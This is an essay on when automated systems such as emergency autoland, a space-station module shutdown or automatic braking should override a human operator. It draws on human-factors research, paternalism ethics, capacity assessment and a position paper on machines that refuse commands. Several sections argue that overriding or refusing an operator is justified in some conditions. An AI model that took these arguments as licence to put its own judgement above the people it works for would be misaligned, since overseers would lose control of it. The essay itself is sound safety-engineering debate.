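# When an autonomous system should override a human operator in a crisis: module shutdown and emergency landing

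## The problem and two example cases

Automated systems in aircraft, spacecraft, cars and power plants can take some safety actions without an order from the person in charge. A car can brake by itself, a reactor can shut down, and some light aircraft can choose an airport and land there. Usually nobody objects. The hard cases are when the operator (the crew member, pilot, driver or plant worker in charge of the system) wants a different action, says nothing, or is unable to judge. If the machine then acts without or against the operator's command, it overrides the operator. Authority here means the power to make one's command prevail when the operator's and the machine's commands conflict. The question is when, if ever, the machine should have that authority.

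Engineers' standard answer is that the human keeps final authority. Inagaki (2006), in *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, asked whether that must hold at all times and in every mode of transport, given that the quality of operators and the time they have to decide differ so much between modes. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argued that safety sometimes requires the machine to take authority temporarily, on its own initiative. They also argued that if a person had almost no time to react, it makes little sense to hold that person responsible merely because the design gave them all the authority.

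### Two constructed cases

Both of the following cases are invented.

A crew member is working alone in one module of a space station. Sensors report a toxic leak, and the reading is climbing. The station's safety program has a fixed response: cut the module's power, stop the ventilation that would carry the gas to the rest of the crew, and close the hatch. As the sequence is about to start, the crew member orders it to stop. She says that she smells nothing, that the same sensor gave a false reading last week, and that she needs the hatch open. She may be right, or she may already be breathing the gas. If the program obeys her and the leak is real, the others are in danger too. If it closes the hatch, it could trap her with the gas or, if the sensor is faulty, needlessly shut a healthy person in a dark, unventilated room.

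In the other case, a pilot is flying two passengers at high altitude in a small pressurized aircraft. The cabin pressure has been falling, and the pilot has drifted off heading and responded late to a prompt on the display. The aircraft's emergency system can take over, divert to a nearby airport and land. When it announces the diversion, the pilot clearly refuses. He says that he feels fine, that the pressure gauge has been unreliable for weeks, and that he is going on to his destination. Lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement while they still feel well, so his feeling fine is weak evidence that he is fit to fly.

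The machine can fail in two ways. It can take over when the operator was right or there was no danger (a wrong override), or it can leave the operator in control and allow harm it could have prevented (a missed override). Designing the machine to make one of these failures less common often makes the other more common.

Something close to the landing case has happened. Aviation Week's *Hypoxia* describes a Cessna Citation that flew over Washington on autopilot at 34,000 feet in June 2023, ran out of fuel and crashed in Virginia, killing all four people on board. Fighter crews sent to intercept it reported that the pilot was slumped in his seat, and the likely cause was lack of oxygen. That pilot was silent, however, so taking control would not have meant overruling him.

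### How a machine can intervene

The mildest intervention is a warning, which leaves everything to the operator. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two stronger kinds with the example of a driver about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by using more force. Under hard protection, the car ignores the steering input for a while. The magazine Flying reports on a form of soft protection for Cirrus light aircraft, which adds pressure on the controls when pitch, bank or airspeed becomes excessive. The pilot can easily overcome this pressure.

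Full takeover goes beyond all of these. Hard protection blocks a particular command, whereas a machine that has taken over must supply every command itself, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Emergency Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, is an example. Some takeovers are brief. Garmin's emergency descent mode brings the aircraft to a lower altitude and levels off so that the pilot can resume flying. Researchers call such a temporary transfer a trading of authority, and either the human or the machine can start it.

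*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a finer scale before any of these products existed. It was about remotely operated underwater vehicles, but its levels of automation have since spread to nearly every field where people supervise machines. The usual modern version has ten levels. Inagaki (2016) shows it in a lecture with an extra level, 6.5.

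| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 6.5 | Tells the human what it is going to do, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the human |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if asked |
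| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human |

In both constructed cases, the important difference is between levels 6 and 6.5. At level 6, the system announces that it will close the hatch, and the crew member can keep it open by ordering the system to stop. At level 6.5, the system makes the same announcement but closes the hatch even if she orders it to stop.

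Real designs can blur that line. The aircraft maker Cirrus describes an optional system for its SR22 that works only above 14,900 feet with the autopilot on, and that monitors key presses and turns of the knobs. If the pilot touches nothing for a set interval, the display shows the question "ARE YOU ALERT?". According to the handbook for the SR20, a sister model, the interval shortens as altitude increases, and a minute without a response triggers a caution for hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body (Cirrus, 2014). After a second minute without a response, the system warns of an automatic descent, and after a third it starts the descent. Until then, pressing any key or turning any knob resets the sequence. Once the descent has started, Cirrus tells SR22 pilots, only disconnecting the autopilot will interrupt it. The pilot can therefore always override the system, but doing so takes a more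 deliberate act after the descent begins.

The scale ranks how much the computer does and whom it informs, but it leaves out why the operator has refused and whether the operator is fit to make that decision. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, also agree with a colleague, David Kaber, that models built on such levels may describe real operators poorly, with a frustrating gap between what the models predict and what people observe in working systems.

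### What can be wrong with the operator

Inagaki and Sheridan sort an operator's possible actions into those the situation requires, those it permits and those it rules out. A missing action is a required one that the operator has not taken, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply. An unsafe action is one the operator is taking that does not fit the situation, such as the lane change above. The machine can supply a missing action or block an unsafe one. The landing case involves both, since the pilot has not descended and insists on flying on. In the module case, the order to stop is unsafe if the leak is real and sensible if it isn't. Whether the machine should intervene depends on its assessment of the situation, which can be wrong.

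The remedy also depends on why the operator is acting as they are. An operator can simply be mistaken. Inagaki and Sheridan use a common three-part account of awareness, in which a person has to perceive the important facts, understand what they mean together, and foresee what will happen next. A driver who never looked in the mirror has failed at the first step, and one who saw the other car but misjudged its speed has failed at a later one. In either case the person can still reason, and good information may be enough to change their decision.

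Impaired judgement is a reduced ability to perceive, reason or choose, for example from low oxygen, illness or disorientation. A warning is much less useful against it because the operator must assess the warning with the same impaired mind. Incapacitation, in the narrow sense, means that the operator cannot act at all. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, uses the word more broadly for a pilot's inability to carry out their duties for physiological reasons, which could include a pilot who still talks and turns knobs. The narrow sense is more useful here because an operator who cannot act also cannot refuse, so a machine that acts in their place is not overriding a command.

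An operator who intends to cause a crash understands the warning and will override any soft protection. Only hard protection or a takeover can stop that person, but either will also stop an honest operator who is right.

Sensors separate these conditions badly. The Cirrus system measures activity, and a confused pilot who turns a knob resets it. Emergency Autoland has a similar gap. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, from the US aviation regulator, the system can start by itself after erratic flying or after an emergency descent, but in both situations it first checks whether the pilot responds. The pilot in the landing case responds. He argues, even. To override him, a machine would need grounds for discounting a clear answer, and these systems do not look for any. (How anyone might test a person's capacity to decide is a matter for the ethical argument.)

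An operator's silence can also be misleading. When a King Air landed itself in Colorado in December 2025, early reports said the pilot was incapacitated. Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) reports the operating company's correction that there were two pilots, who had both put on oxygen masks and let the system continue.

### Why time matters

A warning prevents harm only if the operator notices it, works out what it refers to, believes it, chooses an action and carries it out. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the chance that automatic braking avoids a crash is the chance that the computer recognizes the danger times the chance that it correctly registers that the driver is not braking. For a warning, this product is also multiplied by the chance that the driver then acts. Since that chance is at most one, automatic action prevents at least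 as many accidents as a warning when the sensors are equal.

This result covers only prevented accidents. The same sensors produce false alarms equally often in both designs, but needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning is mostly an annoyance. Waiting for more data would reduce false alarms, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. The delay matters less for automatic action because nobody has to read a warning first. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the example of the automatic ground-avoidance system on US fighter aircraft, which manoeuvres only after the point when a human pilot would have.

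*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a rough guide to when a person can handle a shutdown. If the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is adequate. If it fails within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. Where engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thinks they should not build the plant. For failures in between, heavily practised manual responses can give the operator more time.

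Bainbridge also separates processes that can simply be stopped from those that must be kept stable, like an aircraft in the air. She advises automatic shutdown where it is simple and does little harm. The module would meet that condition if it were empty, but shutting it down with the crew member inside is harmful. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so the machine must fly it competently all the way to the runway.

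Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* defines an emergency as a situation in which recovery is complicated, failure to recover may end in an accident, and the time left before the accident is critically short. He would let automation override a human decision only when immediate action is essential to prevent an accident. This restriction seems sensible, but it helps only if the estimate of the remaining time is sound. In the module case, that estimate comes from the sensor whose reading the crew member disputes.

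### Operators who only watch

So far the argument favours the machine whenever time is short, but automation also weakens the people who are supposed to check it. The National Research Council observed in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) that automation was creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. People in such jobs can lose track of the system's state and lose the skills to run it by hand, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, lists it alongside complacency and excessive trust.

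Bainbridge gave the classic account of how this happens. Manual skill fades without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the process like a beginner, over-correcting and making it oscillate. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that in manually controlled plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over in a hurry doesn't have that time. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about thirty minutes on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill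 than usual. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) examined case studies from three fields in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* to find where these ironies persist.

An operator who says "no" may therefore have lost track of what is happening, but I don't think this is so clearly a further reason to let the machine override. Bainbridge also points out that designers' errors are a major source of operating problems, and an override replaces the operator's present judgement with a designer's earlier one. If the operator can no longer tell whether the computer is right, one of the main safeguards against a wrong override is gone.

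The problem does not affect the two cases equally. A pilot who has spent an hour watching an autopilot fits Bainbridge's description closely. The crew member does not obviously fit it, because she is working in the room where the leak is supposed to be and can see and hear things there that no sensor reports.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Ethical argument can establish whose refusal deserves respect and how much danger to other people changes that, but not how often a gas sensor is wrong. Formal models use such error rates to calculate which policy does less harm, so their results are only as reliable as those rates. Unlike accidents, experiments can put many people through the same emergency under different designs, though usually in a simplified setting. In the driving-simulator studies that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, for example, the experimenters assumed that the computer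 never misread the traffic or the driver, so they left out the errors that make overriding risky.

Records of systems in service involve real sensors and real stakes, but estimating how many accidents would have happened without the machine takes some guesswork. Case reports from spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power show in detail how people and machines disagreed, but they are a skewed sample. Harel notes that stakeholders demand investigations of costly events and care little about cheap ones, so a wrong override that hurt nobody may go almost unrecorded. Surveys show what pilots, crews and passengers would accept, which affects whether they leave a system switched on. The written rules determine who has authority today, though they may assign it badly.

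## Ethical arguments for and against overriding a person

Billings, in *Aviation Automation* (1997), gave the best-known defence of leaving the last word to the human. Charles Billings was a specialist in aerospace medicine, and his book expanded and revised his earlier technical papers on the subject. The argument at its centre has one premise and one conclusion, both of which *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) quotes. With the missing step added, it runs:

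- Humans are responsible for outcomes in human-machine systems.
- It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they do not command.
- Therefore humans must be in command of human-machine systems.

Billings called the conclusion axiomatic for anyone who accepts the premise, so the middle line of the argument is a reconstruction. It requires that command and responsibility go to the same party but leaves open which party. A designer can satisfy it by giving the pilot command, or by relieving the pilot of responsibility for the minutes when the machine is flying. The second option fits what Inagaki and Sheridan say about people who had almost no time to react.

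The word "humans" could mean the crew member in the module, the ground controllers, or the engineers who wrote the hatch program. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the system to perform. It quotes a US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike is exercising little judgement, and that automation can carry out human judgement. On that view, the hatch program also carries out a human command, given months earlier by people who had time to think.

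The crew member could fairly reply that those people have never seen today's sensor reading. That reply is a separate argument for human authority, based on knowledge:

- Some emergencies will be ones that no designer foresaw.
- In such an emergency the operator may know things that the machine does not.
- Therefore the operator's command should prevail.

Billings thought people were good at picking out signals from noise, reasoning under uncertainty and finding analogies for unfamiliar problems, and that computers could match them only in narrow, well-understood situations. Computers have improved greatly since then, but a fixed shutdown sequence is still that narrow. Hobbs and Li similarly use the legend of the golem of Prague, an artificial creature that misreads its instructions, to argue that it is hubris to believe people can anticipate every scenario.

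Aviation Today (1999) describes a Boeing 747 crew who saved their aircraft over the Pacific under stresses that tore off the left elevator and most of the right one, and then landed at San Francisco. The case seems to favour the operator, since the hard protection in an Airbus might have hindered the recovery. When the magazine asked what would have happened in an Airbus, John Lauber of Airbus began with the autopilot, which had been holding altitude and heading while the airspeed decayed. He was right to start there, because a different design might have kept the crew from needing to recover the aircraft at all.

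The argument from knowledge works well in the module, where the crew member is in the room and remembers last week's false reading. It works badly in the aircraft because the pilot, who says a gauge has been unreliable for weeks, would have to use that knowledge with the same judgement that is in doubt. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) warned that most of what researchers know about people and automation comes from cockpit studies and, to a lesser extent, from manufacturing and process control. Applying those findings to a space station is therefore an extrapolation.

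The remaining reason against overriding a person is dignity. Adults run their lives by their own reasons, and overruling them treats those reasons as if they did not count. This can be wrong even when the machine is correct and the person ends up better off, a case the argument from knowledge does not cover. *Human Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021) comes close to this view when it says that technology should amplify human agency and not erode it, and when it objects to visions of driverless cars that relieve people of their roles and responsibilities. But it is discussing daily tasks. In an emergency, the passengers' dignity matters too, and declining to override can also permanently end a person's agency.

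So dignity is better understood as a strong reason to defer to the operator than as an absolute bar to overriding them. The design of the automatic ground-avoidance system on US fighters reflects a similar priority. According to Hobbs and Li, its designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which places the system's main purpose below not interfering with the pilot.

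### Soft paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone against their will for their own good. John Stuart Mill gave the standard example of a permissible case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that a bystander could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg developed the idea in *Harm to Self* (1986) as soft paternalism:

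- Stopping a person violates their autonomy only if their choice is informed and voluntary enough to count as their own.
- An operator who does not know about the danger, or whose judgement is impaired, is not making such a choice.
- Therefore stopping that operator does not violate their autonomy.

Hard paternalism would also stop people whose choices are fully informed and voluntary, and Feinberg rejected it. He doubted that the soft kind deserved to be called paternalism at all. (Despite the similar name, soft paternalism has nothing to do with soft protection. It can justify blocking a command completely.)

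Mill thought that if the bridge is merely risky, bystanders should warn the man and then let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. In the module, the leak is uncertain, the crew member knows about the alarm, and nothing she says sounds delirious, so to protect her own safety, Mill would only warn her. The pilot was also warned, but he has been drifting off heading and responding late, and lack of oxygen could put him under Mill's exception for delirium. Soft paternalism therefore supports overriding the pilot if he is short of oxygen, but hardly supports overriding the crew member.

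Soft paternalism also limits what the machine may do and for how long. The justification lasts only as long as the person's ignorance or impairment. An automatic descent to thicker air fits this well, because it is likely to restore the pilot's judgement, and the system can then ask him again. If he recovers on the way down, understands what happened and still wants to continue to his destination, soft paternalism gives the machine no reason to go on and land for his sake. A closed hatch is much harder to justify this way, because it does nothing to restore the crew member's judgement and takes away her option of leaving.

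### Judging whether someone can decide

These arguments depend on telling an impaired refusal from a competent one. Doctors face the same problem when a patient refuses life-saving treatment. In 1988, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities that make up decision-making capacity: understanding the relevant information, appreciating what it means for one's own situation, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. Capacity can vary by decision and over time, so a person may be able to choose lunch but not surgery, or may lose capacity in the afternoon and regain it by evening.

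The pilot can express a choice. He may also understand the information, at least well enough to repeat what the display told him. He is most likely to fail at appreciation. Someone can recite the effects of low oxygen and still not take seriously that he may be suffering from them now. The pilot seems to make this mistake when he offers feeling fine as proof that he is well. His remark about the gauge doesn't show the same mistake, because a healthy pilot could give that reason, whether or not it is true.

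It would be useful to ask the pilot what he would expect to feel if the gauge were right. If he answers that he might feel nothing unusual, and adds that the oxygen sensor on his finger shows a normal reading, he has shown that he appreciates the danger while still disagreeing with the machine. The crew member could be asked a similar question about her sense of smell, since some toxic gases have no odour. If she answers that she knows this and is relying on last week's fault and a second detector, it would be hard to say that she lacks capacity.

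Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that a person needs only modest capacity to make a choice with little danger, and more as the expected harm of the choice grows compared with the alternatives. This view is known as the sliding scale. If *c* is the person's capacity for the decision and *t*(*r*) is the threshold for a choice with risk *r*, the choice stands when *c* ≥ *t*(*r*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot's capacity is 5 out of 10, that accepting the diversion requires 3, and that refusing it requires 8. The pilot then has enough capacity to accept the diversion but not to refuse it.

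Critics find that result suspicious. A doctor who thinks a refusal is reckless will rate it as high-risk, set the threshold for capacity high and conclude that the patient falls below it. A patient who agrees never faces the harder test, so "incapable" comes close to meaning "disagrees with the doctor". The worry is worse for an override, because the machine that recommends the landing may also supply the danger estimate that sets the threshold. In the module, a reading of great danger would itself raise the capacity the crew member needs to reject that reading.

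Defenders of the scale reply that risk determines how much ability a person needs, not which answer they must give. To find someone incapable, the assessor has to identify a particular failure in how they decide, such as being unable to say what the danger is. Someone who passes the high threshold may refuse, however foolish the refusal looks. Defenders also argue that it is reasonable to treat refusal and agreement differently, because an incapable pilot may die if his refusal is honoured, whereas honouring his agreement may only mean an unplanned night in another town.

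This reply works only if the test is independent of the answer, which a doctor at the bedside can rarely prove. A designer has a better chance of proving it, because they can set the same questions and pass marks for everyone before any emergency, take the estimate of danger from a sensor other than the disputed one, and have a person on the ground judge the answers when there is a link and enough time.

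Under another version, the required capacity stays the same, but the evidence for it must be stronger when more is at stake. This avoids the odd idea that a person can be competent to accept an intervention but not, at the same moment, to refuse it. However, the two versions may lead to much the same decisions when a machine has very little information about the operator's mental state, because it would rarely have strong enough evidence of capacity to comply with a dangerous refusal.

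### Danger to other people

The pilot has two passengers, and the rest of the crew breathe the station's air. That allows an argument that does not depend on anybody's state of mind:

- A person's right to take risks covers their own safety, not the safety of people who have not agreed to the risk.
- The operator's command exposes such people to serious danger.
- Therefore others may stop the operator, using no more force and causing no more harm than they need to.

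Mill's harm principle supports overriding an operator to protect other people. This argument is not paternalistic, because it concerns harm to others and would apply equally to an operator in perfect health. It also does not depend on the operator's capacity to make decisions, which makes it the most useful argument for override in both the module shutdown and the emergency landing.

The argument from harm to others is strongest in the aircraft case. The passengers agreed to fly with a pilot who was fit to fly, and taking over does the pilot little harm if the system can land safely. Even if both passengers understood the danger and wanted to continue, the people under the flight path have not agreed to the risk. The pilot's refusal therefore carries much less weight than it would if he were alone over the ocean. How likely the danger must be to justify an override depends on the expected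 harm, so deciding this requires numbers as well as principles.

In the module, the argument justifies only part of the shutdown. Stopping the ventilation protects the others and, at first, does the crew member little harm. Her distrust of a sensor does not give her the right to keep gas flowing towards them. Closing the hatch with her inside is harder to justify, because she is not attacking anyone and, if the leak is real, she is its first victim. Even if the program may refuse her command, it may not trap her while gentler steps are still available. It could stop the airflow at once, tell her to get out, and close the hatch when she has left or when gas reaches the next module. If gas reaches the next module while she is still inside, the argument may permit closing the hatch anyway. That would sacrifice one person to save several, so it requires much stronger evidence of a leak than the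 evidence of low oxygen needed to divert a flight.

### Consent given in advance

An operator might also agree to the override beforehand. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he does beg, they follow his earlier order. The corresponding argument for machines is:

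- While well and informed, the operator agreed that the machine may act against a later refusal in certain conditions.
- Those conditions now hold.
- Therefore the machine is carrying out the operator's own decision.

When Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, he knew what the danger was, how long it would last and what he would say. A pilot's prior consent is harder to apply. Suppose he agreed that the aircraft could land itself if he became short of oxygen, and he now claims that the gauge showing a shortage is faulty. He did not agree to be overridden because of a faulty gauge. People can also normally change their minds, and a refusal made while competent cancels an earlier agreement. The system therefore still has to determine whether the pilot is impaired before it can rely on his prior consent.

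Broader consent would also cover wrong overrides. The pilot could agree in advance that the system may land the aircraft whenever two independent sensors show low cabin pressure, whatever he says at the time, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. A wrong override would still be a mistake, but he would have accepted that risk in exchange for protection from his own impaired judgement. Leaving a factory setting switched on does not amount to this kind of consent.

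A station crew also has a reason to consent in advance to a rule that lets the system close a module's hatch with someone inside. Before the flight, nobody knows who will be in the module when an alarm goes off, and each crew member is more likely to be protected by the closed hatch than to be behind it. This argument is weaker if one person does most of the work in that module, because she would carry most of the risk for the others' benefit.

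The National Academies' *Recommendations for Ethics Responsibilities and Decision Framework*, written by a committee advising NASA on health standards for long missions, gives three widely accepted conditions for valid consent. The person must be competent, decide free of undue pressure, and understand enough about what they are agreeing to.

Astronauts understand their risks well, because NASA gives them detailed information about risk throughout their training and involves them in analysing it. The committee therefore preferred the term "informed decision making", since "informed consent" presumes that an expert is asking a layperson. It thought astronauts were owed no less honesty for being experts, and cited a US court's view that sophisticated investors are as entitled to the truth as everyone else. But nobody can tell astronauts everything, because some risks of a long mission are unforeseen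 and others are impossible to quantify.

Astronauts may not consent to risk freely. Places on a flight are rare, and after years of training an astronaut may feel pressure to accept whatever risk remains. The NASA rules that the committee cited allowed the agency to remove an astronaut from a mission for declining to take part in research on board. The committee concluded that individual consent cannot settle every question about risk, and noted that NASA already requires the responsible manager to formally accept the remaining risk as well.

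These agreements concern dangers to health and safety. A person who accepts that a mission may injure them has not thereby agreed to let a program shut a hatch against their order. That would need separate consent, based on a disclosure that covers at least which sensors trigger the closure, how often they have been wrong, whether an order to stop has any effect, and what happens to a person inside.

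### What monitoring the mind costs

A machine can distinguish an impaired refusal from a competent one only if it has information about the operator's condition. *Pitfalls of Automation* reports a finding that the operator must be inspectable and predictable to an intelligent system, just as the system must be to the operator. In an aircraft, this may mean logging control inputs, but a long space mission could require much more extensive monitoring.

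In *Concerns of Mental Health Amongst the Stars*, Bowers discusses AI tools for psychological support on such missions. These tools might track mood, sweating, heart rate and sleep, and analyze an astronaut's voice and personal logs. Bowers warns that astronauts may experience continuous monitoring as control rather than care. Because they compete hard for places, they may also fear that what they reveal will keep them off a future mission. She therefore wants limits on who can see the data and what they can use it for. The National Academies committee had similar concerns about health data in general, especially sensitive data that mainly benefits later crews. It mentioned a "trusted broker" who would stand between astronauts and the people using their records.

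Privacy affects safety as well as comfort. If a crew member suspects that one bad week of readings could end her career, she has a reason to hide symptoms or take the sensor off. The system would then assess her capacity using data she has learned to influence. Even when she is candid, the data may be misleading. According to Bowers, CIMON, an assistant that talks with astronauts, had problems interpreting language and recognizing emotions in early use.

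An emergency override needs much less personal data than a month of voice analysis. A fingertip reading is more relevant to whether the pilot is short of oxygen, and it is far less intrusive. If the override is the only purpose, there is little justification for collecting more.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz wrote about authority as a right to be obeyed, which is different from the power discussed so far. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that someone normally has this right over a person when the person will better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the authority's directives than by working things out alone. Applied to the aircraft:

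- The pilot already has strong reasons to stay alive and to keep his passengers alive.
- If he is short of oxygen, he will do better by those reasons if he follows the emergency system than if he follows his own judgement.
- Therefore the system's directives have authority over him in this matter.

Raz's account excludes matters, such as whom to marry, where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Where to land with a failing cabin is not one of them. The account also explains why the pilot's refusal does not settle whether the system may override him. If the system has authority over him, it is because following it would help him do what he has reason to do better than his own judgment would, whether or not he agrees.

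That holds only where the machine is the better judge, which varies by person and subject. The hatch program might have authority over a visitor who has never seen the sensor but none over the engineer who repaired it yesterday. Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds a long column of whole numbers and gets a fraction, the mistake is clear even if it is tiny, while an error of thousands may be invisible to anyone who does not redo the sum. People can therefore disregard an authority's clear mistakes without re-examining all its decisions. If the module's sensor reported a concentration above 100 per cent, the crew member could reject the reading on sight. Last week's fault is a good reason to check the sensor, but it does not make today's reading a clear mistake.

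A right to be obeyed is also different from a justification for using force. A pilot follows a directive if he hands over the controls because the system advises it, but not if the system takes them from him. Raz's argument can show that the pilot ought to give way, but justifying a forced takeover also requires an appeal to soft paternalism or to the danger to the passengers.

### Machines that refuse and machines that take over

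Two papers turn arguments like these into designs. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, start from the claim that a machine which always obeys is sometimes unsafe and not very useful. Their paper is a position paper, with examples and a sketch of a procedure but no working system. A machine would check whether a command is feasible, safe, acceptable by legal and ethical norms, and efficient. If it refuses, it has to give reasons that the user can examine. In certain cases the user can then insist:

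| Machine's reason for refusing | Can the user insist? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The table's rows on safety distinguish paternalism from preventing harm to others. According to the paper, nearby workers cannot consent to a risk as the operator can. Under this table, the crew member cannot insist on keeping the ventilation running, because the gas would reach her colleagues. A pilot could insist on continuing when flying alone over empty country, but not with passengers aboard.

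The paper is less consistent about users who endanger only themselves. In one example, a robot guide dog's blind owner tells it to go while a driver is running the red light. Slavkovik and colleagues place this among the cases of direct, serious harm in which the operator should have no choice, yet their table and discussion of safety let users insist when they are the ones in danger. Soft paternalism could reconcile the two positions, because the owner does not know about the car and so is not making an informed choice to risk his life. In another example, a surgeon who orders a medical robot to take a risky approach knows the risk and has weighed it, but the patient bears that risk.

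Users who insist on safety grounds have to show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for what follows. This works for the surgeon but not for the pilot, because if low oxygen has made his refusal unreliable, his acceptance of liability is equally unreliable. A scheme like this would need to test the user's capacity before giving their insistence any weight.

Refusing a command is also a smaller step than taking control. In an earlier paper, *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control?*, Narayanan (2019) designed a program that weighs a duty to intervene against the driver's autonomy. The program uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the speed is high-risk" can be partly true. Speed counts as fully low-risk up to 40 miles an hour and fully high-risk from 80, with a gradual change in between.

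Three sensors measure speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and position in the lane. One part of the program uses the readings to assess whether taking control is right, meaning required by duty. Another assesses whether it is good, considering the effect on the driver's autonomy. A third combines the two assessments and outputs a decision to take control when doing so is both right and good.

In a simulated run of 308 samples, the program favoured taking control in 61, found no ethical reason to do so in 227, and placed 20 in a grey zone. Narayanan chose the settings for demonstration, so these numbers show that the program can produce an answer but don't measure how often a real car should take over. His analyses are also inconsistent about which judgement most affects the result. In one, the final output was closer to the judgement of duty, while in another, the judgement about autonomy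 had the most influence.

A bigger problem is that the program uses no information about the driver. It makes both judgements from speed, distance and lane position, with different thresholds for each. The driver's autonomy is supposed to be half of the decision, but the program does not take into account what the driver wants, why, or whether the driver is awake. Narayanan also suggests using the same rules in reverse, so that the car hands control back once they no longer favour taking it. A driver who had fainted would then get control back as soon as the road was clear. Narayanan notes that the program could take other inputs, but it omits the information about the person that the ethical arguments require.

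Hobbs and Li argue that building an ethical AI may be practically impossible, and that it is more realistic for people to aim to use AI ethically. This is sound advice for overrides. People should decide openly and in advance whether to value the pilot's refusal above the passengers' safety, since sensor data cannot settle that question.

### Who answers for a wrong override

Suppose the emergency system lands the aircraft against the pilot's protests, a passenger breaks an arm, and mechanics then find that the cabin pressure had been normal. By Billings's reasoning, it would be unfair to blame the pilot, who was not in command. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with some machines there may be nobody to blame, a problem he called the responsibility gap. He reasoned that if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its makers cannot predict what it will do and its operator cannot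 control it, so neither meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

For the systems in the two cases, the gap is fairly narrow. The station's program follows a fixed rule. Someone wrote that rule, someone chose the alarm threshold, and someone left the sensor in service after last week's false reading. Each may have contributed only a little, but an investigation could identify them. The gap would be wider if the machine had learned from data when to disregard an operator's refusal and nobody could explain why it disregarded this one.

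In practice, blame may fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish described this in 2019 as a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human can end up absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it. A pilot could be blamed for not disconnecting the system if it lands wrongly, or for interfering if he disconnects it and crashes.

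The transfer of liability that Slavkovik and colleagues propose could produce the same result. It seems fair that someone who forces a machine to comply should answer for what follows, and the rule would discourage people from doing so carelessly. But if the crew member keeps the hatch open because the sensor raised a false alarm last week, and this time the leak is real, she would be liable for a decision that a badly maintained sensor made reasonable. A fairer rule would make her liable only for the part of the risk that she could judge for herself, and the sensor's owner would remain liable for the sensor.

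Hobbs and Li hold designers, researchers and programme managers accountable for a system performing well, and operators for using it as intended. By that division, designers are responsible when the system wrongly overrides a pilot who used it properly. But if manufacturers are liable only for wrong overrides, they have a reason to build systems that leave a confused pilot in control, and if they are liable only for failing to override, they have a reason to build systems that override a competent one.

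## Calculating when an override does less harm

Weighing wrong overrides against missed ones is partly arithmetic. A designer needs to know how often the machine misjudges the situation and the operator, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Error rates for braking and changing lanes

In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe or safe and determines whether the driver is acting in response. U and S stand for traffic that is actually unsafe or safe, and A and NA for a driver who is actually acting or not acting. Quotation marks indicate the computer's classification. P("U" | U) is therefore the probability that the computer detects unsafe traffic, and P("U" | S) is the probability that it classifies safe traffic as unsafe.

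For braking, the missing action, the computer checks the driver only after judging the traffic unsafe. When the danger is real and the driver has done nothing, the chances of preventing an accident are, in symbols:

- Warning: P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(driver brakes | warning)
- Automatic braking: P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA)

With invented rates of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, the warning prevents about 75 per cent of these accidents and automatic braking prevents about 94 per cent.

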